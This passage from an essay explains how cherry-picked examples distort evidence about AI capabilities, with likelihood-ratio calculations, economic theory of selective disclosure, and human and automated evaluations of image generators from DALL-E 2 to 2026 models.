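Under three hypotheses, a new image generator draws an unusual request correctly with probability 0.9 (reliable), 0.2 (unreliable) or 0.001 (nearly incapable). If someone chooses a request, generates one picture and publishes it whatever it looks like, a correct picture is 4.5 times as probable from a reliable generator as from an unreliable one (0.9/0.2), and 200 times as probable from an unreliable generator as from a nearly incapable one (0.2/0.001).

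A developer who generates ten pictures and publishes the best will almost certainly get a success from a reliable generator. An unreliable generator that fails 80% of the time will fail on all ten with probability 0.8^10, or about 0.11, so it produces at least one success in 89% of such batches. A nearly incapable generator does so in 1% of them. A published success therefore favours "reliable" over "unreliable" by only about 1.12 to 1, but favours "unreliable" over "nearly incapable" by about 90 to 1.

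| Attempts behind one published success | Reliable over unreliable | Unreliable over nearly incapable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 to 1 | 200 to 1 |
| 10 | 1.12 to 1 | 90 to 1 |
| 100 | 1.00 to 1 | 10.5 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |

Choosing the best of ten therefore removes most of the evidence about reliability but little of the evidence that the ability exists. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is a natural measure of evidence, because likelihood ratios from independent observations multiply and so their logarithms add. By this measure, the best-of-ten picture provides about 8% as much evidence as a random success for "reliable" over "unreliable", and 85% as much for "unreliable" over "nearly incapable". A forecaster who started with a one-third probability on each hypothesis would put 82% on "reliable" after one random success. After a best-of-ten success, the forecaster would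 put only 53% on "reliable" and 47% on "unreliable".

Adding more pictures of the same kind provides little extra evidence. If the developer fixes nine requests beforehand and shows the best of ten pictures for each, nine successes favour "reliable" over "unreliable" by about 2.8 to 1. If the picture shown for each request were instead chosen at random, nine successes would favour "reliable" by more than 700,000 to 1.

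Publishing all ten attempts at a single request would settle whether the model is reliable. If nine of the ten succeed, the odds favor "reliable" by about 95,000 to 1, and if three succeed, they favor "unreliable" by about 23,000 to 1. The developer has already made the other nine pictures, so the only real drawback of showing them is a worse impression.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, and often they aren't. If a generator makes the same mistake every time, as DALL-E 2 may have done when it mixed up which cube was red, ten attempts are hardly more likely to produce a success than one. Selection then does less harm, because the attempts vary less. The formula also assumes that the person choosing can recognise a success. This is easy for a picture of an astronaut on a horse but harder for an explanation of a joke, where a developer may pick the most fluent explanation instead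 of the most accurate one. That doesn't help the audience much, since they are likely to make the same mistake.

### Prompts chosen after the results

Developers can choose among prompts as well as outputs. If all the prompts are equally difficult, the same formula covers both kinds of choice. Someone who tries ten prompts, generates ten pictures for each and publishes the best one has made 100 attempts. With a hundred prompts, they have made 1,000 attempts, and the published picture is weak evidence even that the generator is more than barely capable.

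Some prompts are harder than others, and showing random samples for a prompt does not correct for how the developer chose it. A narrow generator might always succeed on 10% of unusual prompts and always fail on the rest, while a broad one always succeeds on 90% and fails on the rest. If the developer settles on one prompt in advance, a success favours the broad generator by 9 to 1. If the developer tries twenty prompts and publishes one that worked, the narrow generator succeeds at least once 88% of the time, and the ratio falls to 1.14 to 1. A grid of random samples for the published prompt would contain only successes with either generator. The random grids in the DALL-E 2 paper have this limitation because they are all for gallery prompts.

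How much a gallery's size tells a reader depends on how many prompts the developer tried. With the narrow generator, a developer who tried 20 prompts would get at least nine good pictures less than once in 10,000 times. With 100 prompts the chance is about 68%, and with 200 it is above 99%. Nine good pictures would therefore almost rule out the narrow generator if the developer had tried 20 prompts, but would hardly count against it if the developer had tried 200.

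### An unknown number of attempts

People who see a demonstration rarely know *n*, the number of attempts behind it. They can still work out a discount by giving each plausible value of *n* a probability and using those probabilities to average the chance of a publishable success under each hypothesis. Dividing one hypothesis's average by another's gives the likelihood ratio. Suppose 1, 10 and 100 attempts seem equally likely. The average chance is then 97% for a reliable generator, 70% for an unreliable one and 3.5% for a nearly incapable one. The likelihood ratio is about 1.4 to 1 for reliable over unreliable, and about 20 to 1 for unreliable over nearly incapable.

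Both ratios are well below those for a single random success. Almost all the evidence for reliability comes from the possibility that the developer tried only once. The possibility of 100 attempts is the main reason the evidence that the ability exists is weaker, because a nearly incapable generator's chance of producing a success comes mostly from that case.

The problem is worse when the number of attempts depends on how well the system does. A developer who keeps trying until something works will eventually have a success to publish, as long as the chance of success per attempt, *p*, is above zero. The example then has a likelihood ratio of 1 between any two hypotheses that give the system a nonzero *p*, and only the time or money spent could distinguish them. This is a bigger worry when attempts take little effort, as with drawing pictures, than when they are slow, as with Gato's real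 robot arm, which took up to twenty seconds for each attempt at stacking blocks.

A label can narrow the range of possible values of *n*. DeepMind printed Gato's first three captions "without cherry-picking", so readers knew that *n* was 1 for each. OpenAI's label "Selected" was honest, but readers could infer from it only that *n* was more than 1, so most of the uncertainty remained.

### When the best results are more informative than random ones

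Economists studying a closely related problem found that selection sometimes helps the person who sees the results. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares two ways of learning about an unknown quantity, such as a student's ability. An examiner can set a question at random or let the student pick the best of *k* questions. In the simplest version of the model, each result is the student's true ability plus random noise, and the examiner knows *k*.

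Whether the chosen result is more accurate depends on the shape of the noise. If the noise is normally distributed, the highest of many draws varies less than a single draw. The best of ten is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the student's true ability, but its standard deviation is only 0.59 times that of a single draw. An examiner who knows that the result is the best of ten can subtract 1.54 standard deviations and get a more precise estimate than from one random question.

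If the noise is exponential, very high draws are more common. The standard deviation of the best of ten is then about 1.24 times that of one draw, so selection makes the examiner worse off. With noise from the Gumbel distribution, which lies on the boundary between these cases, choosing the best of *k* raises the result by log *k* and leaves its spread unchanged, so the examiner can subtract log *k* and have an estimate as precise as one from a single draw.

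Let *F*(*x*) be the chance that the noise is below *x*. Di Tillio and colleagues proved that a larger pool always helps if −log *F* is log-concave (its logarithm curves downwards) and always harms if it is log-convex (its logarithm curves upwards). Roughly, selection helps when the upper tail is thin, so that the best results bunch together. With normal noise, an examiner who sees the best result from an ever larger pool eventually learns the student's ability exactly.

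This seems to conflict with the best-of-ten calculation, in which selection removed most of the evidence about reliability. The conflict arises partly because that calculation counts each picture as either a success or a failure. Once a generator can succeed at least once in ten attempts, further improvement doesn't change the best result. When quality is graded, the best result can keep improving, so the best of ten poems may be better evidence about a model than the best of ten sums.

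Another difference is that the examiner always sees the student's best answer, even when it is bad, whereas developers mostly publish when they have something good. If a developer promised to publish the best of ten pictures regardless of quality, that would be a better test of whether the ability exists than a single random picture. An unreliable generator would fail the single-picture test 80% of the time and the best-of-ten test only 11% of the time, while a nearly incapable one would still almost always fail both. Publishing only good results is closer to what statisticians call truncation, in which people see only results above some cutoff. Di Tillio and colleagues found that truncation harms the evaluator under normal noise, the same case in which choosing the highest draw helps.

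The benefit also depends on knowing *k*. A result 1.54 standard deviations above the average student is expected from the best of ten answers by an average student, or from a single answer by a much better one. An examiner who doesn't know *k* cannot tell these students apart. An earlier version of *Strategic Sample Selection* (2018) extended the analysis to cases where the evaluator is unsure about the selection or doesn't anticipate it. People looking at an AI showcase are usually in this position.

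### What to infer from a missing error rate

A developer who publishes examples without a success rate may have measured the rate and left it out because it was low. Two papers from 1981 argue that a rational audience should treat this kind of omission as a very bad sign.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many there are and may say nothing, but cannot lie, perhaps because the buyer can count the apples later and demand a refund. If the box held three apples, the seller could get a better price by announcing "at least three" than by staying silent. The same is true of any number above zero, so a buyer who hears nothing should conclude that the box is empty. Similarly, "at least six" must mean exactly six, because a seller with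 seven would have said seven. Since buyers assume the worst consistent with the seller's statement, the seller does best by disclosing everything.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman who can conceal any of his data about a product but cannot falsify it. He also considered a buyer who has time for only *k* of the salesman's *N* observations. The salesman then shows the *k* most favourable, and the buyer infers that none of the others is better than the worst one shown. Similarly, if OpenAI had generated 100 pictures for a gallery and shown the best nine, a viewer could conclude that the other 91 were no better than the weakest of the nine.

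That conclusion requires the viewer to know that there were 100. In Milgrom's main model, buyers can check the seller's statement "I have reported everything I know". He noted that a seller could conceal information more easily if buyers could not verify *N*, and suggested this as a promising extension but did not explore it. People looking at a curated demonstration normally cannot verify *N*.

Applied strictly to PaLM's jokes, the theory would require readers to assume the lowest success rate compatible with the whale example, which is barely above zero. That is too harsh, for a reason given in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985). The paper examines why company managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would affect their share price. If investors can't be sure that a manager has the information, a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for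 one who has no news. Investors therefore lower their estimate of the company's value when they hear nothing, but not all the way to the worst case.

A small calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose people think that a model's success rate could be anything from 0 to 100% with equal probability, and that there is a probability *q* that the developer measured it. A developer who did measure it publishes the rate if it is higher than what people would assume from silence. Call that assumed rate *s*. Silence can come from a developer who never measured, in which case the expected rate is 50%, or from one who found a rate below *s*, in which case the average is *s*/2. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

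*s* = [(1 − *q*) × ½ + *q* × *s* × *s*/2] / [(1 − *q*) + *q* × *s*]

If there is a 50% chance that the developer measured the rate, *s* is about 41%. If the chance is 90%, *s* is about 24%. *s* falls to zero only when everyone is certain that the developer knows the rate, as in the apple example.

For PaLM, *q* is hard to judge. Explanations of jokes are hard to score, so Google may never have calculated a success rate. But its researchers wrote the jokes and presumably read the explanations, so they probably had at least a rough idea of how many were wrong. For DALL-E 2, OpenAI had already paid judges to compare thousands of pictures, and could have asked them whether the pictures of unusual scenes matched their captions. In both cases, readers had good reason to lower their estimates, but not to assume that the systems nearly always failed.

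Dye's argument also has a gap when applied to AI labs. A company that could easily measure a rate, but expects to dislike the result, can choose not to measure it and then truthfully say it has no figure. When measuring is easy, the lack of a measurement should therefore also count as mildly bad news.

People in experiments tend not to be this suspicious. In Jin, Luca and Martin's *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), pairs of people played a game in which the sender could disclose private information to the receiver or keep quiet. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback on their mistakes. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and senders who expected more trust withheld more, so withholding was at least partly a sensible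 response to trusting receivers.

Most forecasters who looked at DALL-E 2 in April 2022 could not test it for three months, and by then they had already changed their forecasts.

All three releases reported some measurements and omitted others, which should have made the omissions more suspicious. A lab that publishes dozens of scores has the staff and the habit of measuring, so it is harder to believe that it never checked the ability in its headline example. In a laboratory experiment described in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders who could disclose two attributes instead of one revealed more unfavourable information, because they expected receivers to be especially suspicious of a single missing attribute. The receivers did not become more suspicious. If readers of AI announcements behave the same way, a long table of benchmark scores may reassure them about an ability that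 it doesn't cover.

Withholding a result is also different from choosing among results, and people need to correct for both. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment designed to measure the two effects separately, in which senders disclosed genuine evidence from a larger pool. The results matched the theory's main qualitative predictions, and in interpreting them the researchers emphasize selection over concealment. Demanding honesty in AI showcases does not address selection, because viewers of a gallery can still infer the wrong success rate when every picture is genuine and the developer answers every question truthfully.

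These are laboratory games with small stakes, and forecasters who follow AI closely may be more careful than the average participant. But a sender in a game has one audience and one piece of news, while AI announcements also pass through journalists and social media users, who again select the most striking examples.

### Three announcements in six weeks

Another possible reason to shorten timelines in spring 2022 was that PaLM, DALL-E 2 and Gato were announced within 38 days, which felt to many people like an acceleration.

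Suppose that a forecaster already expected six major releases a year, at random times. A six-week window then contains 0.69 of them on average (6 × 6/52). The Poisson distribution, which describes how random events bunch together, gives the chance of three or more in that window:

1 − e^(−0.69) × (1 + 0.69 + 0.69²/2) ≈ 0.03

Three or more releases in those six weeks is weaker evidence of a change than a 3% coincidence would normally be, because nobody had picked out the six weeks in advance. Noticing a busy period after it has happened is another way of choosing the best of *n*. A year contains eight or nine separate six-week windows, and the chance that at least one of them has three or more releases is about 25%. If the six weeks can begin on any day, the chance is above 40%.

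The cluster is still some evidence of a faster pace. If the true rate had doubled to twelve a year, the chance of three or more releases in a given window would be about 16%. If someone had specified the window beforehand, the cluster would favour the doubled rate by about 5 to 1. But the chance of at least one such window somewhere in the year is 79% at the doubled rate and 25% at the original rate, so a window picked afterwards favours the doubled rate by only about 3 to 1. Counting the releases over the whole year would be a better way to tell whether the pace had increased.

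The count also depends on what qualifies as a major release. Someone who starts a list after seeing PaLM and DALL-E 2 may include Gato because it continues a pattern, even though they would have ignored it in a quieter month.

Announcement dates are an unreliable guide to the pace of progress because companies choose when to publish. If three labs finish systems in September, December and March and all announce them in April, the field has still produced one advance every three months. Because DALL-E 2 was so similar to GLIDE, much of what it showed in April reflected progress made in 2021 and was not evidence that progress had sped up in spring.

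Forecasters also have to avoid counting one cause several times. Suppose someone wants to know whether simply making neural networks larger will keep producing new abilities. They think an impressive result from any one lab has an 80% chance if it will and a 40% chance if it won't, which is a likelihood ratio of 2. Three independent results would have a combined ratio of 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1.

But all three labs trained large neural networks on very large collections of data, and all benefited from the same progress in chips and training methods. Once the first result is in, the others are less surprising whether or not the trend will last. If the chance of each later result is then 95% under one hypothesis and 90% under the other, the three together give 2 × (0.95/0.90)², or about 2.2 to 1, so the second and third announcements would have added very little.

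The true figure in 2022 was probably between 2.2 and 8, because demonstrations involving a joke, a picture and a robot arm test different abilities. Several pictures from a single generator overlap much more as evidence, and so do the forecasts of several people who shorten their timelines after reading the same thread.

### From an ability to a date

Even perfect knowledge of what a system can do doesn't give the date of general AI. A forecaster has to ask how much more likely the system's abilities would be in a world where general AI arrives early than in one where it arrives late. The chance of seeing an example, given a date, is

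P(example | date) = Σ P(example | ability) × P(ability | date)

where the sum covers each level of ability the system might have.

In this invented example, a forecaster gives general AI a 20% chance of arriving by 2036. If it does arrive by then, they think a 2022 image generator would have a 50% chance of being reliable at unusual scenes, a 40% chance of being unreliable and a 10% chance of being nearly incapable. If it doesn't arrive by then, the probabilities are 25%, 50% and 25%. The success rates are the same as in the earlier example.

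| What the forecaster learns | Likelihood ratio for general AI by 2036 | New probability (from 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| The generator is definitely reliable | 2.0 | 33% |
| One random attempt succeeded | 1.6 | 29% |
| The best of ten attempts succeeded | 1.2 | 23% |
| The developer kept trying until something worked | 1.0 | 20% |

Selection reduces the change from nine percentage points to three. Even if the pictures' quality were certain, the change would be at most thirteen points, because unusual pictures are a limited guide to general AI. Over two years, Cotra's odds on transformative AI by 2036 rose by a factor of about 3. Using the numbers in the table, more than five independent best-of-ten demonstrations would be needed to justify a change that large.

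Someone who thinks image generation reveals more about general intelligence will choose different figures and get a larger change. The calculation cannot show that they are wrong, but to do it they must state how closely they think the ability and the date are connected, and many disagreements about timelines are about that connection.

How strongly a forecaster expected a demonstration also limits how much it should change their forecast. By Bayes' rule, evidence that they expected to see with probability *e* can multiply the probability of a hypothesis by at most 1/*e*. If they thought there was an 80% chance of a demonstration like DALL-E 2's that spring, seeing it can raise a 20% forecast to 25% at most, however relevant the ability is. This is why the machine learning practitioner on LessWrong, who already had short timelines, could find the April news impressive and barely change their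 estimate. A written prediction is very useful here because people can easily misremember what they expected once the news is out.

The importance of reliability also depends on the event being forecast. An employer who wants to replace a worker needs a system that rarely fails unnoticed, so a forecast of widespread automation depends heavily on failure rates, which selected examples leave out. The first appearance of an ability matters more if a program can check the results. If a system has a 20% chance of solving each maths problem of a certain kind, it will solve about 89% of them within ten independent attempts, and users will get those solutions if the checker recognises correct answers. The best of ten attempts is then an accurate measure of what the system offers users. In 2022, no comparable program could check whether PaLM had understood a joke.

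### Failures that someone went looking for

Critics can select examples too, and the same arithmetic applies. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *n* attempts is 1 − *p*^*n*. A single attempt is eight times as likely to fail with the unreliable generator as with the reliable one (0.8/0.1). If a critic makes ten attempts and publishes the worst, the reliable generator fails at least once 65% of the time and the unreliable one almost always, so the ratio falls to about 1.5 to 1. After 100 attempts it is almost exactly 1 to 1. Even a system that is right 99% of the time has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts.

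In June 2022, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, published a well-known set of GPT-3's failures in an essay for The Economist, which argued that neural networks of the time were not conscious. He and a colleague, David Bender, had asked GPT-3 nonsensical questions, and it had answered as if they made sense. When asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, it gave a time of 18 hours and 33 minutes. It also gave a date for the second time the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt. Hofstadter concluded that GPT-3 was "cluelessly clueless", with no idea that it had no idea what it was saying.

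*Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* (2022), a reply on LessWrong, changed the prompt to tell GPT-3 that some of the questions might be nonsense and that it should answer those with "yo be real". GPT-3 could then pick out nonsense of the kind Hofstadter had used. The reply argued that GPT-3 had gone along with his questions because it was continuing a question-and-answer text, not because it could not tell they were absurd.

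Hofstadter's examples are good evidence of what GPT-3 did by default, which mattered to anyone planning to rely on its answers. They are much weaker evidence that it lacked the underlying ability, since a one-sentence instruction changed the result. Ability probably matters more than default behavior for a forecast, because if an instruction can bring out an ability, developers can probably train a model to use it without the instruction.

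The reworded prompt also has a weakness: it warns GPT-3 to expect nonsense, when Hofstadter was partly testing whether it would notice the nonsense itself. A proper test would mix his questions with odd but sensible ones, because a model that answered "yo be real" to everything strange would get all of Hofstadter's questions right while showing very little understanding.

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer who experimented extensively with GPT-3, argued in the 2020 essay *GPT-3 Creative Fiction* that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. A model might fail because of a badly worded prompt, too few examples, poor settings or bad luck, and then succeed on another attempt. But to succeed at something difficult, it must have the relevant knowledge. This fits the best-of-ten calculation, in which a selected success was still strong evidence that the ability existed.

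A success proves little if luck, copying or a hint in the prompt could explain it. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guesses at random has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. Failures cannot prove that an ability is absent, but they can make it unlikely. If skilled people would find a working prompt 80% of the time when the ability exists, and they search and find nothing, the odds that it is absent rise fivefold. A critic who tries only one wording has searched much less, so the odds should shift less.

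## Tests of image generators from DALL-E 2 to 2026

People outside OpenAI began counting DALL-E 2's failures soon after they got access to it. By August 2022, they had found that viewers accepted, on average, about one in five of its pictures of simple scenes as matching the prompt.

### How many attempts a good picture took

DALL-E 2 generated ten pictures per prompt in about twenty seconds. Dave Orr described his first tries in the LessWrong post *Playing with DALL·E 2* (2022) and warned that there was "some cherry picking going on" behind the amazing pictures people saw online. It often took a few prompts to get one, so the person posting it might have looked at dozens of images or more.

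Orr's own results varied widely between requests, and one came out right twice in ten tries. Both pictures he posted of a girl in a forest with "butterfly ideas" came from the first batch. But when a reader asked for a cat looking into a mirror and seeing a different animal, DALL-E 2 drew good reflections of the wrong thing. Orr got a sensible picture only after he worked out the arrangement himself, erasing the reflected cat with the editing tool and asking for a dog in its place.

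Another LessWrong user, Swimmer963, spent probably dozens of hours on the system and wrote up the results in *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do* (2022). Swimmer963 worked for half an hour on a scene that someone on Twitter had failed to get, in which two dogs in Roman uniform on a pirate ship look at New York City through a spyglass. DALL-E 2 would draw the city and the ship, or the dogs in uniform with their spyglasses, but not everything together. Swimmer963 spent another half hour on an image of a woman in which only her eyes were full of stars.

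A user who ran only ten prompts in half an hour would have seen 100 pictures. If each picture had a 3% chance of being right, the user would have had about a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, so the real success rate for the dogs was probably below 3%.

Swimmer963 also noticed that DALL-E 2 could give one character a list of traits, but with two characters it seemed to assign the traits mostly at random. It blended Captain America with Iron Man even though it could draw each of them separately. OpenAI had reported the same fault with the red and blue cubes, and it also affected the sort of picture people wanted to make.

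### Fourteen difficult prompts

Gary Marcus's June article followed a small test he had run with two colleagues, reported in *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2* (Marcus, Davis and Aaronson, 2022). They gave DALL-E 2 fourteen prompts and looked at all ten pictures for each. For five of the prompts, at least one picture met the whole request, but there was no prompt for which all ten did.

They chose prompts to expose weaknesses they suspected, and made them much harder than the ones in circulation. They ran three candidate prompts through Google's image search to see how easily such pictures could be found, then dropped two and changed the third. The results therefore don't show how well DALL-E 2 handled ordinary requests. But the test is fairer than a collection of failures, because they reported every prompt they ran, including the ones DALL-E 2 got right.

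Most of the successes were narrow. Only one of ten pictures showed a pear cut into seven pieces arranged in a ring, and only one showed an elephant behind a tree with its trunk on one side and its back legs on the other. No picture showed someone paying for a quarter-sized pizza with a pizza-sized quarter. Based on the paper's descriptions, about ten of the 140 pictures were fully right, and about half of those came from one prompt, for a couple in evening wear caught in a downpour "with no umbrellas".

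That prompt also shows how rough an estimate from ten pictures is. Marcus and colleagues ran it three times with slightly different wording and got six, five and two correct pictures.

Marcus and colleagues distinguished two standards of success. If a graphic artist will choose from the results, it is reasonable to judge the system by its best picture out of ten or a hundred. AI that people can trust where safety is at stake has to meet a much higher standard. DALL-E 2 passed on five of the fourteen prompts by the artist's standard and on none if every picture had to be right. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had greeted the release by tweeting "AGI is gonna be wild". Marcus and colleagues doubted that the system was progress towards the common sense and reliability that AGI would need. Fourteen prompts are too few to settle that question, but they show that the answer depended heavily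 on how a forecaster measured success.

### Counting 1,350 pictures

In *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation* (2022), the Harvard psychologists Conwell and Ullman left little room for selecting examples. They used 15 relations that earlier research had studied or proposed as basic to human thinking. Eight were physical (in, on, under, covering, near, occluded by, hanging over, tied to) and seven involved an agent (pushing, pulling, touching, hitting, kicking, helping, hindering). Conwell and Ullman also listed six objects, such as a teacup and a knife, and six agents, including a child, a robot and an iguana.

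For each relation, they drew five random pairs of items from the lists, with a few restrictions (for example, only a blanket could cover something). This gave 75 short prompts, such as "a box on a knife". If OpenAI's content filter rejected a prompt, they replaced its second item with another chosen at random. They kept the first 18 pictures for each prompt, 1,350 in all.

The judges were 169 people recruited online, not counting 11 whom the researchers dropped for failing attention checks. Each judge saw ten of the prompts, one at a time, above a grid of all 18 pictures, and selected every picture that matched. The researchers reminded them in the instructions that all, some or none might match. On average, 23 people judged each picture.

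On average, judges accepted pictures 22.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 18.3% to 26.6%). They accepted scenes with an agent more often (28.4%) than scenes with only objects (16.9%). Touching had the highest acceptance rate of any relation, at 42%, and no relation was significantly above 50%.

The judges may have been too generous in some cases. Conwell and Ullman suspected that people who see one robot touching another, under the words "a robot helping a robot", will persuade themselves that the picture matches. They suggested showing such pictures without the label and asking people what they see. On the other hand, random pairs produce scenes that few users would request. The judges also saw no drawings by people, so nobody knows how often they would have accepted a competent artist's "teacup under a cylinder".

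Orr had tested whether DALL-E 2 could combine concepts into something it had never seen by asking for a kitten in the style of pop art, and concluded that it could. Conwell and Ullman held that compositionality also requires a grasp of the rules that connect things, including relations such as "on". DALL-E 2 easily drew a spoon in a cup but not a cup on a spoon, so they concluded that it had probably seen many spoons in cups and had not learned "in" or "on" as such. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one pair of prompts. A proper test would reverse many prompts and compare the results, as other researchers later did with DALL-E 3.

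### What the average hides

An image generator that fails on most attempts can still fill a gallery with good pictures if someone picks the best of several attempts at each prompt. If a viewer accepts each picture with a probability of 22%, independently of the others, the chance that they accept at least one of ten is 1 − 0.78^10, or about 92%.

But agreement varied widely between prompts. It was 87% for "child touching a bowl" and 11% for "a monkey touching an iguana". At 87%, ten attempts are practically certain to include a success. At 11%, the chance is about 69%, so all ten attempts would fail almost a third of the time. Someone who put the average of the two rates, 49%, into the formula would conclude that ten failures in a row almost never happen, even for the monkey and the iguana.

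This also means that at most 92% of prompts would produce at least one acceptable picture in ten, and only if agreement were 22% on every prompt. If agreement were instead 100% on 22% of the prompts and zero on the others, only 22% of prompts would produce one. A tester who reported just the average could not tell these two generators apart, though the difference matters a great deal to a user who wants one particular scene. DALL-E 2 was somewhere in between.

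In the earlier invented example, one success picked from ten attempts raised the chance of general AI by 2036 from 20% to 23%. Learning that the generator was definitely unreliable would have lowered it to 17%, because in that example unreliability was slightly more likely if general AI was far off. The 22% result came close to showing that. On those assumptions, a forecaster who shortened their timeline a little because of the gallery in April should have lengthened it by more than that in August.

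### The same prompts on DALL-E 3

In *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025), Fu, Lee and colleagues gave Conwell and Ullman's prompts to DALL-E 3, the successor to DALL-E 2, and asked 30 psychology students to judge ten pictures per prompt. DALL-E 3 often has a language model rewrite the user's prompt. Fu and colleagues told it not to, and repeated the request until it used the original words, so their test differed slightly from ordinary use.

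Agreement rose for every relation. For "in", "on" and "near" it went from below 40% to above 80%.

The researchers changed 25 of the 75 prompts for DALL-E 3, whose content filter blocked some of the originals, so the comparison isn't exact. They replaced kicking with hugging and hitting with chasing. They also had the monkey touch a teacup instead of an iguana, so they never retested the iguana prompt, which had 11% agreement. These changes probably don't explain the improvement, because the main statistical test appears to cover only 50 pairs of prompts, the number that stayed the same, and the gain there was large.

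Fu and colleagues ran a further test, prompted by the spoon and cup example. They took 30 prompts from the six relations that DALL-E 3 handled best, swapped the two items in each, and generated new pictures for both versions. Agreement was lower for the reversed prompts. It fell most for "on", "in" and "chasing", where swapping the items changes the meaning and often makes the scene odd, as with a rabbit chasing a tiger. It hardly changed for "near" and "touching", where swapping them does not change the meaning. Most of the worst pictures showed the right items but in the wrong relation or with their roles exchanged.

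Fu and colleagues take this as a sign that DALL-E 3 still relied on scenes that were common in its training data. To check, they had GPT-3 estimate how probable each prompt was, and found that more probable prompts got higher agreement. But the correlation was only 0.09, far too weak to explain much of the difference between prompts, perhaps because the probability of a sentence is a poor measure of how often a scene appears in pictures. The reversed prompts are better evidence that DALL-E 3 relied on common scenes.

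They also wrote 60 prompts with two relations, such as a spoon tied to a box that is near a cylinder. A few combinations did well, but agreement was fairly low for most. Some of that drop occurs because the probabilities multiply. A generator that gets each relation right 80% of the time, independently, will get both right only 64% of the time, and all five relations in a more complex scene about a third of the time. People notice this as a sudden collapse on complex scenes, although the generator's accuracy on each relation hasn't changed.

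### Human ratings in 2025 and 2026

No one has published results from running Conwell and Ullman's prompts on the newest generators. Later human ratings use different prompts and scales, so systems can be ranked within one test, but their scores can't be compared with the earlier 22%.

In *SANEval* (Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026), four experts rated 500 pictures from six generators on a scale from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the prompt. The prompts specified details such as a particular colour for each object, an exact number of suitcases, or a dog to the left of a cat. On summary scores with a maximum of 1, OpenAI's GPT Image 1 scored 0.93 for spatial relations, 0.89 for numbers and 0.97 for colours, while Google's Nano Banana scored 0.92, 0.87 and 0.91. Scores for shapes were lower, at 0.85 for GPT Image 1, 0.68 for Nano Banana and 0.43 for ByteDance's Seedream 3.0.

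These scores are high for the things DALL-E 2 did badly, such as putting each colour on the right object. But they are averages of graded ratings, and a picture can get a decent grade despite an error. Each category also has only about 17 pictures per generator, so a gap of a few points between two systems means little.

*Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026) is much larger, with 18 generators and 1,000 prompts for each quality that professional annotators scored from 1 to 10. On matching the prompt, GPT Image 1 averaged 5.5 and GPT Image 1.5 averaged 7.6. GPT Image 2 led with 9.0, just ahead of Google's Nano Banana 2.0 at 8.8 and Nano Banana Pro at 8.7. The benchmark shares its name with a family of generators it ranks, which is a reason for some caution, but the best of that family came only fifth overall.

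GPT Image 1 therefore looks excellent in one test and mediocre in the other, but the results don't contradict each other. The annotators for *Qwen-Image-Bench* scored it on different prompts, alongside successors that were plainly better, and may have used the scale differently. A forecaster can learn from the larger test that GPT Image models improved a lot from one to the next under the same conditions.

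### Programs that score pictures

Human judges are slow and expensive, so most comparisons of image generators rely on programs. In *SANEval*, a language model lists the objects, properties and positions specified in the prompt. An object detector then draws a box around each of those objects it finds in the image. The program checks positions by comparing the centres of the boxes. To check colours, shapes and textures, it crops the image to each box, asks a second model a question such as "What color is the dress?", and compares the answer with the prompt.

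Its scores were far below the human ones:

| | Spatial | Number | Colour | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1, human ratings | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| GPT Image 1, program | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Seedream 3.0, human ratings | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Seedream 3.0, program | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.50 |

The program scored many more pictures than the experts did, so the rows don't cover the same set of pictures. Even so, anyone who saw only the program's figures would think that GPT Image 1 placed objects wrongly more often than not. They would also miss the largest difference in the table, which is on shapes. The experts rated GPT Image 1 twice as high as Seedream there, but the program scored the two almost the same.

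One likely cause is that the detector misses some objects, and each missed object counts as zero. Pramanik and colleagues checked 24,012 of the detector's boxes by hand and found that 96.6% were correct, but this check could not reveal missed objects. The scores also depend heavily on vocabulary. Without the step that lets "seabird" count as "albatross", scores for the same pictures fell by 43% to 76%.

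On the 500 pictures that the experts had rated, the correlation between the program's scores and theirs was 0.22, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. That figure uses average human ratings rounded to whole numbers, and without the rounding it drops to 0.10. Two older scoring programs had correlations of about zero. The experts agreed closely with one another, so disagreement among them doesn't explain the low correlations. But most of the pictures were good, and it is harder for any scorer to rank pictures that differ only a little.

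Programs that score images need to be rechecked against human judgments as generators change. When *GenEval* (2023), one of those older programs, appeared, its verdicts matched those of human annotators 83% of the time, and the annotators matched each other 88% of the time. According to *LLaDA-Image* (2026), a technical report on a newer generator, GenEval scores are now so close to the top that small differences mean little, and its rankings can differ substantially from people's preferences.

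Other kinds of scorer have similar problems. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve of them with human scores on 2,400 pictures from older generators, and none was reliable in every category. The best correlation was 0.77 for colours but only 0.53 for the positions of objects on the page. CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to rate how well a picture fits its prompt, was not the best in any category. A program that predicts how attractive a picture is, like the one OpenAI used for DALL-E 2's "artistic" captions, had a correlation of at most 0.20 with the human scores.

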